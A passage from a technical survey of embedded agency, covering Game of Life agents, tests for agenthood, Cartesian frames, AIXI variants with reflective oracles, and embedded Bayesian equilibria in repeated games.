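The measure can rank designs that are identical when modelled as policies. Suppose one robot stores a single copy of its lookup table, and another stores three copies and follows the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption in a year, the single table fails with probability 1% and the majority with probability about 0.03%. Both robots start with the same policy, but the one with three copies has the higher value, as long as its longer program is within the limit.

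Orseau and Ring's own example uses John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. Its utility is 1 for every step on which the heart survives, but nothing inside the square has to represent this goal. Small travelling patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial square may have to detect and avoid them. As the agent moves and interacts with surrounding cells, the boundary between it and the rest of the grid may blur or disappear.

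One objection is that a theory with so few assumptions is of little use. The difficulty is all in $\rho$, which has to describe the whole world, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into" it. They also accept that for narrow AI their framework may be a step back from Russell's, because it hides the loop of actions and observations and so makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. The formula assigns a value to a photograph just as it does to a program. It avoids the puzzles of an agent reasoning about itself only because somebody outside evaluates every possible starting string and picks the best. This defines the best design but doesn't give the programmers or the agent a way to find it.

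### When a policy reappears

Lewandowski and colleagues keep the agent inside the world but assume more about how the world works. Their *universal-local environments* can simulate any algorithm, and they apply the same rule at every location, using only a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life has both properties. Predicting one cell one step ahead requires only the 3 × 3 block around it. Predicting it two steps ahead requires a 5 × 5 block, and ten steps ahead requires a 21 × 21 block, or 441 cells.

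An agent in such a world is an automaton that the grid simulates. It consists of input cells $X$, output cells $Y$ and internal cells $\Theta$, whose contents at a given moment are $x$, $y$ and $\theta$. Two functions describe it:

$$\theta'=u(x,\theta),\qquad y=\pi(x,\theta)$$

In reinforcement learning terms, $x$ is an observation, $y$ an action, $\theta$ the agent's memory or network weights, $u$ its learning rule and $\pi$ its policy. One step of the automaton may take $k$ steps of the grid.

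Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, for some $k$, the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect the internal cells within $k$ steps, then the automaton is a policy with memory, facing a partially observable MDP whose hidden state is the whole grid. The next internal state is a function of $x$ and $\theta$ because nothing else can affect it. The proof also assumes that the output depends only on $x$ and $\theta$. Without this assumption, a glider could alter a signal after the automaton had written it, much as a worn motor can prevent the robot from carrying out its decision to dock.

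If an internal block has 3 × 3 cells and $k$ is 2, all 40 cells around the block can affect it within two steps. If the designer has counted only five of them as inputs, a glider arriving through the other 35 can change the automaton's memory without registering as an observation. The same $x$ and $\theta$ can then lead to different internal states, so there is no function $u$ and no policy that acts on these inputs. Averaging over the unseen cells doesn't give a policy that stays the same from place to place, because the average depends on what is nearby, as with the water in the robot's case. Without such a policy, the Bellman equation and the value of a policy don't apply. Orseau and Ring's measure still works because it doesn't need a boundary.

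The designer could instead count all 40 cells as inputs. The internal cells then satisfy the condition even when a glider hits them, because the damage is now an observation followed by a memory update. But $u$ is then the physics of the region, not the learning rule the designer had in mind, and an empty patch of grid has an update rule in the same sense. Each of the 40 cells matters in some configuration, so a narrow input channel can satisfy the condition only if we consider just the configurations where something shields the rest of the block, as a computer's case or a skull does imperfectly.

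Embedding also limits what the agent can do. An automaton with $n$ internal cells has at most $2^n$ internal states, while the grid is unbounded. The automaton can't be smaller than a minimum size, so it can't observe the finest details of its world. If each of its steps takes many steps of the grid, the world changes while it computes.

### Interactivity and the big world hypothesis

These limits are one way to make sense of the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that the world is bigger than any agent in it. An agent that can't store a permanently good solution may do better to keep adjusting an approximate one. To measure an agent's ability to keep adapting, Lewandowski and colleagues define its *interactivity* over the next $T$ steps as

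$$I_T=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's next $T$ inputs and outputs, either from nothing or given the past. An agent that always does the same thing scores about zero, because its future is simple. An agent that chooses its actions by tossing coins also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past.

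Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures the capability for continual adaptation, and call this proposal speculative. One reason to doubt it is that a machine can score high on interactivity without ever learning anything. If a machine plays the same 1,000 random bits in a loop, describing its future takes about 1,000 bits from nothing, but hardly any once the past contains a full pass of the loop. The machine therefore scores close to 1,000, which is about as much as a machine with so little memory can score.

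The version they use in experiments closes this loophole. Since $K$ is uncomputable, they give the agent a predictor of its own behaviour and compare two errors over the next few steps, one with the predictor frozen and one with it still learning. The score is the amount by which learning reduces the error. A loop soon stops scoring because, once the predictor has learned it, further learning doesn't reduce the error. They prove that an agent maximising this score is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The score drops to zero as soon as the predictor stops learning, and the predictor can catch up with the policy if the policy stops changing. This result depends on the objective, since a thermostat that only has to keep a room warm can do so for years with a fixed rule, even in a big world.

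The experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues had no outside world. A policy network received its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produced the next one, while a linear predictor learned to predict these actions. They compared deep linear networks with ReLU networks, which replace negative numbers with zero between layers. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, which a linear predictor can follow for a while and then has to relearn. Extra width helped a little, and extra depth helped a lot. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single layer can, but depth changes how fast training can alter the function.

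The contrast may be better evidence about training than about embedded agents. The networks had at most four layers, but planning ten steps ahead made them behave like 40-layer networks during training. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability could explain part of the ReLU network's failure.

### Who draws the boundary

The theorem about automata assumes that someone has already sorted the cells into inputs, outputs and memory, although the grid itself has no such labels. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that, in general, whether a system is an agent likewise depends on a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that the observer brings.

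On a common account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. But the boundary can be drawn in more than one place. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Programs have the same problem. A robot that uses a random number generator can be correctly described in two ways. If the generator is inside the boundary, the robot has a random policy, and if it is outside, the robot has a deterministic policy and receives random numbers as observations.

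Goals are just as hard to identify from behaviour. A thermostat stuck at 20° behaves exactly like one whose goal is to set the room to 20°, and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. The observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to rule out such goals. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour the observer counts, just as whether an agent learns depends on the set of policies used to describe it.

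Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, and that they have neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a proof. One could reply that choosing a boundary only settles which system we are talking about, just as a person's weight depends on whether we count the suitcase they are holding. They anticipate this reply and rest their case on the other three conditions as well. They call the commitments arbitrary, which seems too strong, because some frames predict a system's behaviour far better than others, and they suggest predictive power as one way to choose.

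The mathematics of policies makes the boundary problem worse because it represents both the agent and the environment as rules that give probabilities for the next signal after any history. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) points out that swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

This symmetry connects two quantities, both measured in bits. An agent's *empowerment* is how much its actions influence what it later observes, and its *plasticity* is how much its observations influence what it later does. The agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, each player's moves are the other's observations, so Alice's influence over Bob equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

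There is also a trade-off between the two quantities, because their sum over the same stretch of time can't exceed a limit set by the number of possible actions and observations. For example, suppose a mouse is in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on, so the mouse gets as much new information as possible but has no control. In the rightmost room, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing new from seeing it.

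Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. By their mirror result, the room's empowerment equals the robot's plasticity and vice versa, so whenever the robot meets this criterion, the room does too. The criterion can therefore detect an interaction without showing which side of it is the agent. It also excludes any robot in a fully deterministic maze, because the robot's plasticity is zero when nothing in its observations is random. Abel and colleagues suggest fixing this by measuring how observations affect the agent's memory instead of its actions.

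### Two tests for agents

A better test would treat the robot and the room differently. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose counting a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

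In their example, a mouse on an icy track can go left or right. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right succeeds 70% of the time and going left 30%. An experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left and lets the mouse run many trials. If the mouse switches to going left, its choice depends on the consequences of going each way. The experimenter also checks that the mouse stops responding to such changes when its choice affects nothing. Further experiments separate goals from means. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

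A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the device on when the room was cold. The thermostat and its designers, taken as one system, pass because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. The cleaning robot with a two-entry lookup table fails for the same reason as the thermostat. A trained network with frozen weights generally fails too, although the training process that produced it passes. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents often get their goal-directedness from whatever created them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of functional agency on their test.

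Whether the test can reveal anything beyond the policy depends on how the system finds out about the change. If it has to learn from repeated trials, as the mouse does, its history policy determines whether it passes. A Q-learning robot passes, and so does any other robot with the same history policy. If the experimenter may also correct the probabilities stored in a planner, the planner passes and the lookup table fails, even though the two robots had the same policy until then.

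Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had proposed a test that needs no experiments, only a record of behaviour. It compares two ways of explaining the record. A *device* is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is something that pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}$$

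They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. A device could react to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion deterministic rules. An agent could have one of four goals, each being to reach a particular balloon. The numbers they report imply these odds:

| Behaviour | Better explained as | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
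| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | agent | almost 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | agent | about 700 trillion to 1 |

The last verdict holds only if the observer allows agents to change goals. Otherwise, the same path is better explained as that of a device, by about a trillion to one. This is a numerical example of the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe.

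The two tests give different results for AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that proposes moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues note that a mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short, so their test strongly favours describing it as an agent. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the frozen network isn't an agent, because it would keep playing to surround territory even if the rules changed to penalise doing so.

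Kenton and colleagues object that the behavioural test uses only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent pursuing a blockage. They also object that the test gives little information when few behaviours are possible. The cleaning robot has only four deterministic state policies, so two bits identify any of them, and no description in terms of goals could be much shorter.

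Their own test has a different weakness because it requires someone to change how the world responds and to make sure the system can find out about the change. Its results also depend on how the experimenter frames the situation. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the mouse's position looks like its goal. When a human and a robot share one goal, the test labels them as a single agent. The behavioural test seems good enough for predicting a system in familiar conditions, but someone worried about what a system will do after conditions change has more reason to run the experiment.

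### Cartesian frames

If there are many legitimate boundaries, it would help to be able to move between them. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, supply a calculus for this. A *Cartesian frame* is a matrix. Each row is a way the agent could choose to be, each column is a way the environment could be, and each entry is the world that results. Scott Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses someone deciding about an umbrella:

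| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never take it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The rows are deterministic policies. An agent that can't see the weather has only the top two, and one that can see it has all four. In this framework, an agent can *observe* whether it is raining if, for any two of its rows, it also has a row that matches one of them when it rains and the other when it is sunny. An agent can *control* a fact if some row guarantees it and another row rules it out. Both agents control whether they carry an umbrella. If we add a column in which a meteor destroys the earth before the agent is born, neither agent controls this any longer, because no row guarantees an umbrella.

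No agent can observe a fact that it controls. If the agent could observe whether it was carrying the umbrella, it would have a row that matches "never take it" in worlds where it has the umbrella and "always take it" in worlds where it doesn't. No such row can exist, because in the rain it would have to give a world without an umbrella if it gave one with an umbrella, and the reverse. Oesterheld and colleagues' deterministic agent had a similar problem when it knew the value of both options, since it would always have preferred the one it was not going to choose.

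Moving the boundary between agent and environment changes the shape of the matrix. Suppose the robot's program signals "clean" or "dock", its motor works or sticks, and its battery is full or low. This gives eight possible worlds. The matrix has four rows and two columns if the motor is part of the agent, but two rows and four columns if the motor is part of the environment. The same eight worlds fill it either way. The robot without its motor is then a *subagent* of the robot with it, just as a player is a subagent of a team. Transposing the matrix swaps the agent and the environment.

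Within each frame, the agent is still separate from its environment and chooses freely among the rows. Garrabrant and colleagues assume this freedom, so the framework doesn't help an agent that can work out which row it will choose, as in the five-and-ten problem. They also leave probabilities for the columns to later work, and an agent can't maximise expected utility without them.

The choice of frame can determine what an agent should do. Garrabrant and colleagues describe Newcomb's problem as a matrix with two columns, one for a full opaque box and one for an empty box. Taking both boxes gives $1,000 more in either column. But *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also allows a column to specify what the world is as a function of the agent's behaviour. With a perfect predictor, the matrix then needs only one column, in which taking one box gives $1,000,000 and taking both gives $1,000. Both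 matrices are valid Cartesian frames, and the formalism has no rule for choosing between them.

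## Theories of ideal agents that predict their own actions

A Cartesian frame does not represent an agent's beliefs, but an agent that learns from inside the world needs beliefs about that world, and therefore about itself. Several theories of such beliefs start from AIXI, the ideal dualistic agent, and change what its hypotheses are about.

### What AIXI has no beliefs about

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent considers every computable environment $\nu$ and predicts the next percept by averaging over them:

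$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a),\qquad w(\nu\mid hae)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}$$

The initial weight of $\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, so each additional bit halves the weight. AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward under $\xi$. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents AIXI as the first complete theory of AI, although any real system can only approximate it.

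AIXI needs very little experience to predict well. If a 100-bit program describes the true environment, AIXI's total expected surprise over an endless history is at most about 100 bits more than it would be if AIXI predicted with the true probabilities.

The second equation shows where AIXI is dualistic. The weights change when a percept arrives but not when AIXI takes an action. AIXI has beliefs about what would follow each action but not about which action it will take. If water in the cleaning robot's casing makes it dock at odd moments, an AIXI controlling the robot learns nothing about the water from the docking itself.

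AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers. A program can approximate each environment's probabilities from below, with estimates that never fall. But to choose between two actions, AIXI must determine which is worth more, and its estimates can keep switching which one ranks higher. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that AIXI is not even *limit-computable*, meaning no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choices. A version that accepts nearly optimal actions is limit-computable, but still harder to compute than the environments. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, and the 100-bit guarantee doesn't apply there.

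### The grain of truth

An agent has a *grain of truth* if its hypotheses include, with positive weight, the process that produces its experience. Its predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even if the world keeps changing. Kalai and Lehrer introduced the condition in 1993 for infinitely repeated games in which every player sees every move. They proved that Bayesian players who satisfy it end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

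The condition is easy to satisfy with a short list of hypotheses. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues retell Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Each player assumes that the other will cooperate until some round and defect from then on, or defect forever as soon as anyone defects. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, which is another policy on the same list.

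A longer list often lacks the best reply. Adding the missing policy changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's list. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If both players follow deterministic policies and learn to predict each other perfectly, one of them must lose the next round despite knowing what the other will play, which no rational player would do. Results like this led many people to doubt that any large class of policies could contain the best replies to itself.

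### One model for actions and percepts

The most direct fix is *joint AIXI*, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and print percepts, whereas joint AIXI's print the entire history, including actions. Joint AIXI predicts a percept by how often the weighted programs continue the history and latest action with that percept. Programs that predicted the action gain weight, so the agent treats its own actions as evidence about the world.

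This can make a simple environment hard to learn. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and the environment echoes that number back as the reward. AIXI soon learns this, because "repeat the action" is a short program. The closest hypothesis in joint AIXI's mixture is "random actions, each followed by a correct echo", and its weight halves with every action because it gives both actions equal probability. Programs that predict the actions better can outweigh it even if they predict the echo worse. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequence of actions the agent never becomes reliably confident of the echo, and the probability it gave in advance to an unbroken run of correct echoes tends to zero as the run gets longer.

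The fault arises because some programs in the mixture stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. The missing share is the probability that the history ends. *Normalising* means rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that normalised predictions approach certainty in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions. So even on the bad sequence, joint AIXI rarely assigns much probability to a wrong echo. It might assign 60% to the right echo, 0.01% to the wrong one and the rest to the history ending, and normalising would raise the 60% to 99.98%. Nobody knows whether the result extends to environments with chance in them, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

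The negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the actions. No program can print the bad sequence, and a deployed joint AIXI might never produce it, because it picks its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the worst case because joint AIXI is still outside its own hypothesis class, so there is little else to assume about what it does. They also describe a variant that keeps the joint programs but changes their weights only when a percept arrives. This variant can learn any environment that AIXI can, including the echo, but its actions no longer raise the weights of the programs that predicted them.

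### Machines that can query their own behaviour

An agent can be among its own hypotheses only if there is a way to stop the regress in which player 1 simulates player 2, who is simulating player 1. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano stopped it with *reflective oracles*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A reflective oracle takes a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and answers the question "Is the probability that $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ greater than $p$?" The machine $T$ may itself use the oracle.

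This seems to allow a contradiction, since $T$ could query the oracle about whether $T$ will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, $T$ would always output 0, and if it always answered no, $T$ would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$, which is 1/2 in this case. If it answers yes or no with equal probability, $T$ outputs 1 exactly half the time, so both answers are allowed.

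An agent can use the oracle to predict another agent without simulating it. Ten questions with well-chosen values of $p$ are enough to pin down a probability to within a thousandth. The agent can also use the oracle to decide. If two actions have values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ between 0 and 1, it specifies a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\,\big[\,1+V(a)-V(b)\,\big]$$

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.4 the probability is 0.65, so the answer is yes and the agent takes $a$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because either action is optimal. The whole procedure is a machine with access to the oracle, and such machines are the agent's hypotheses. An AIXI built in this way, known as *reflective AIXI*, can therefore be part of a world that another one considers.

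Wyeth and colleagues use this construction to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem for a class containing every computable policy. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up randomising nearly evenly. The randomness comes from the oracle, which breaks the tie when both sides of the coin are equally good. An older argument by Foster and Young seems to rule this out, because adding a tiny random amount to each payoff would almost surely destroy the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal.

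Bayesian planning can fail when players don't know what game they are in, because a player may never try an action it wrongly thinks is dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that each such player acts almost optimally given what the others do tends to 1. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate these players, but it can never determine how good the approximation is.

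All the players have to use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify this for separate agents. The choice of oracle matters because an oracle can assign any probabilities to a machine that runs forever without an output, and every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings.

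### An agent unsure of its own policy

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has a second mixture, $\zeta$, over the policies it might be running. It updates $\zeta$ on its actions and its environment mixture $\xi$ on its percepts. At each step it chooses

$$a_t\in\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward if the agent takes $a$ now and $\zeta$ generates all its later actions. Self-AIXI therefore optimises only its next action and predicts the others. Once $\zeta$ has learned that the agent improves its choice at every step, the predicted future includes those improvements, and the agent acts as if it had planned further ahead. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

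Such an agent can lose reward by underestimating how well it will choose later. Suppose a robot can take a reward of 0.6 in the hall or enter a room with two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing. It knows which button is worth 1 and would press it. But if its self-model assigns a probability of one half to pressing each button, it values entering the room at only 0.5, so it stays in the hall. Unless its behaviour elsewhere improves its self-model, it never learns that it would have pressed the right button.

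Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but their proof has gaps. It assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. Two later papers, by Wyeth and colleagues and by Meulemans and colleagues, satisfy this assumption using reflective oracles. The proof also assumes, roughly, that the agent's self-model doesn't fall much further short of optimal play after an unusual action than after a typical one. Nobody has found a class of hypotheses for which this holds, and Meulemans and colleagues show that it fails for mixtures with AIXI's preference for short programs. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) removes the need for such assumptions by making Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time. The robot then sometimes enters the room and sees itself press the right button. However, the agent becomes only nearly optimal, because it never stops taking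 random actions.

Self-AIXI updates its mixture over policies separately from its mixture over environments, so it can learn that it tends to cooperate without concluding anything about whether an identical machine in the next room will cooperate.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues use a single mixture over universes. A *universe* $\lambda$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action of the agent and each possible next percept, so it describes the agent together with everything the agent interacts with. An *embedded Bayesian agent* has a mixture $\rho$ over universes and updates it on both actions and percepts. Joint AIXI's beliefs have the same form, but Meulemans and colleagues use an oracle to extend the class of universes so that it includes universes containing such agents.

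The mixture yields a self-model, $\rho(a\mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e\mid h,a)$. In the main version of the theory, the agent ignores the self-model and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the environment model. This is action-evidential choice, so it has the same problem with the kitten. Meulemans and colleagues prefer it to causal choice because it permits more cooperation, and because today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The agent must also give every possible history a positive probability, which they call a *grain of uncertainty*. This avoids the division by zero that occurs when an agent is certain of its own next action. Including one universe in which everything happens at random satisfies this condition.

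An action can be evidence about other agents because a universe may contain several with something in common. They may be copies of one AI model, or may have arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. To measure this, Meulemans and colleagues split a universe into the agent's policy $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$, and compare its weight with what it would be if the two were independent:

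$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the other player is its copy and a 90% chance that the other player's policy is drawn independently from the same prior. If a policy has a prior weight of 1/1000, the universe in which both players run it has a weight of about 1/9,900, compared with one in a million if the draws were certainly independent, which gives $S\approx 6.7$ bits. For a common policy with a weight of 1/4, $S$ is only about 0.4 bits, because two players might easily share it by chance.

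If $S$ is zero for every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Any difference in their behaviour therefore comes from the embedded agent's prior beliefs about how it relates to the rest of the world.

### Twins that don't know they are twins

In the usual twin prisoner's dilemma, each player knows from the start that the other is its copy. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents must work this out over repeated rounds. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent cares only about its payoff in the current round.

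Let $q$ be an agent's probability that the other player is a copy, which will do whatever it does. If the other player is not a copy, it cooperates with some probability $x$ whatever the agent does. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: }2q+(1-q)\,2x\qquad\qquad \text{defect: }q+(1-q)(1+2x)$$

The $x$ terms cancel in the comparison, and cooperating is better whenever $q$ exceeds 1/2.

At first the agents are doubtful and both defect. But each mutual defection is evidence that they are copies, because for two copies to act alike only one policy has to be of that kind, whereas for two unrelated players both policies do. Let $\alpha$ be the prior probability of a copy, and $m_k$ the probability that a policy drawn from the prior defects for $k$ rounds against a defector. After $k$ mutual defections,

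$$q_k=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

For illustration, let $\alpha$ be 10%. Suppose 2% of policies always defect against a defector, and in each round half of the other policies that have not yet cooperated do so for the first time.

| Round | $m_k$ before the round | Probability of a copy | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | defect |
| 2 | 0.51 | 18% | defect |
| 3 | 0.27 | 30% | defect |
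| 4 | 0.14 | 44% | defect |
| 5 | 0.08 | 58% | cooperate |

From the fifth round on, they cooperate forever. If $\alpha$ is 1%, the probability of a copy never rises above 34%, so they defect forever. In general, they end up cooperating if and only if $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is greater than the weight of the policies that never stop defecting, which is 2% here.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be large, because describing two copies takes about half as many bits as describing two different agents of the same complexity. They also prove that a prior that favours short programs always makes an agent's own policy informative about its environment. This doesn't guarantee cooperation. Suppose it takes three bits to specify that the other player is a copy, which makes $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ about 1/8. The twins then cooperate only if the policies that never stop defecting against a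 defector have a total weight below 1/8. These include "always defect", which is a very short program, and "defect first, then copy the other player's last move". Whether the twins cooperate could therefore depend on the programming language used to measure program length.

### Equilibria among embedded agents

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a different action assumes that everyone else's policy stays the same. Two cooperating twins are not in a Nash equilibrium, since either would do better by defecting alone. Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs about the universe, including what its actions reveal about the others, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens.

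Their main theorem is that embedded Bayesian agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in finite time, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. It applies to infinitely repeated games in which agents see one another's moves and know their own payoffs. Each agent must have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, and must plan perfectly over an infinite future.

The second condition of the equilibrium doesn't cover what would have followed an action that nobody takes. Once the twins are certain to cooperate, the ordinary rules of probability can't determine what one would do if the other defected. To get an answer, Meulemans and colleagues start with slightly uncertain beliefs and let the uncertainty shrink to zero. If the small remaining probability is on both players defecting, a defector expects the other to defect as well, and cooperation is best. If it is on the agent defecting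 alone, a defector expects a payoff of 3 instead of 2, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, even though the two sets of beliefs agree about everything the twins will ever see.

In an *embedded equilibrium*, all the players share these answers. They also share a probability distribution over the universes that could have existed, which might reflect genetic kinship or a designer's decision to run copies. Agents in repeated games also converge to embedded equilibrium behaviour if they all start with exactly the same mixture. Meulemans and colleagues leave nature or a designer to supply the distribution, just as Garrabrant and colleagues leave the modeller to choose a Cartesian frame for Newcomb's problem.

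Meulemans and colleagues prove that outside repeated games, when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. The concept therefore excludes almost nothing in this setting. Suppose a robot is convinced that it will never be rewarded again if it cleans the hallway. It stays out of the hallway, never sees anything that contradicts this belief, and acts optimally given that belief. Ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem. Thompson sampling helps them, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting it to embedded agents.

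### What the agent still takes for granted

A dualistic agent can imitate much of this. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary agent certain of the single environment $\rho(e\mid h,a)$ would behave exactly like the embedded one. They also describe an ordinary Bayesian agent with the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. If the agent gives this hypothesis enough weight, it comes to cooperate with its twin, falsely believing that it causes the twin to cooperate. The embedded version adds a true account of why the actions match and a reason to expect the match in advance. The two kinds of agent can also behave differently if they explore by sampling from their hypotheses, because their hypotheses differ.

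The embedded agent also assumes that it will carry out its plan. Suppose it has learned that robots that drive through puddles start docking at odd moments. Because it sets its self-model aside when planning, it expects to choose well after the puddle and sees no reason to go round. The ignorant agent made a similar mistake about self-modification when it assumed that its current policy would choose all its later actions. Meulemans and colleagues also define an agent that, like Self-AIXI, optimises only its next action and uses its self-model to predict the rest, so it could foresee the odd docking and avoid the puddle. Their convergence theorems don't cover either agent after it has driven through a puddle, because they assume that the agent's policy produces its actions.

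No computer could run any of these agents exactly. Meulemans and colleagues propose the *reflective universal inductor* as an alternative to reflective oracles. It predicts worlds containing agents that use the inductor itself. Its oracle answers questions only about the inductor's own predictions, so it doesn't need made-up probabilities for machines that never produce an output. However, all agents that use the inductor must have the same prior, and each can plan only a limited number of steps ahead before relying on its self-model.

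Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI but see its unlimited computation as a serious drawback, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself. Like the realistic agent, reflective AIXI would gain nothing from faster code.

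## What simple learning agents do when the assumptions fail

No computer can run reflective AIXI, but Q-learning and similar algorithms run on a laptop, so researchers can violate an assumption and observe what happens. These algorithms don't model themselves as part of the world. Their behaviour when an assumption fails depends on which quantity they estimate from experience.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

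The model that Langlois and Everitt built around the function $\mathcal{P}_A$ is called a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It separates two policies that an ordinary MDP treats as one. The *virtual policy* $\pi$ is what the agent chose, and the *empirical policy* $\dot\pi$ is what actually happens:

$$\dot\pi(a\mid s)=\mathcal{P}_A(a\mid\pi,s)$$

When its battery is low, the cleaning robot with a worn motor has the virtual policy "always dock", but its empirical policy is to dock with probability 0.7 and clean with probability 0.3.

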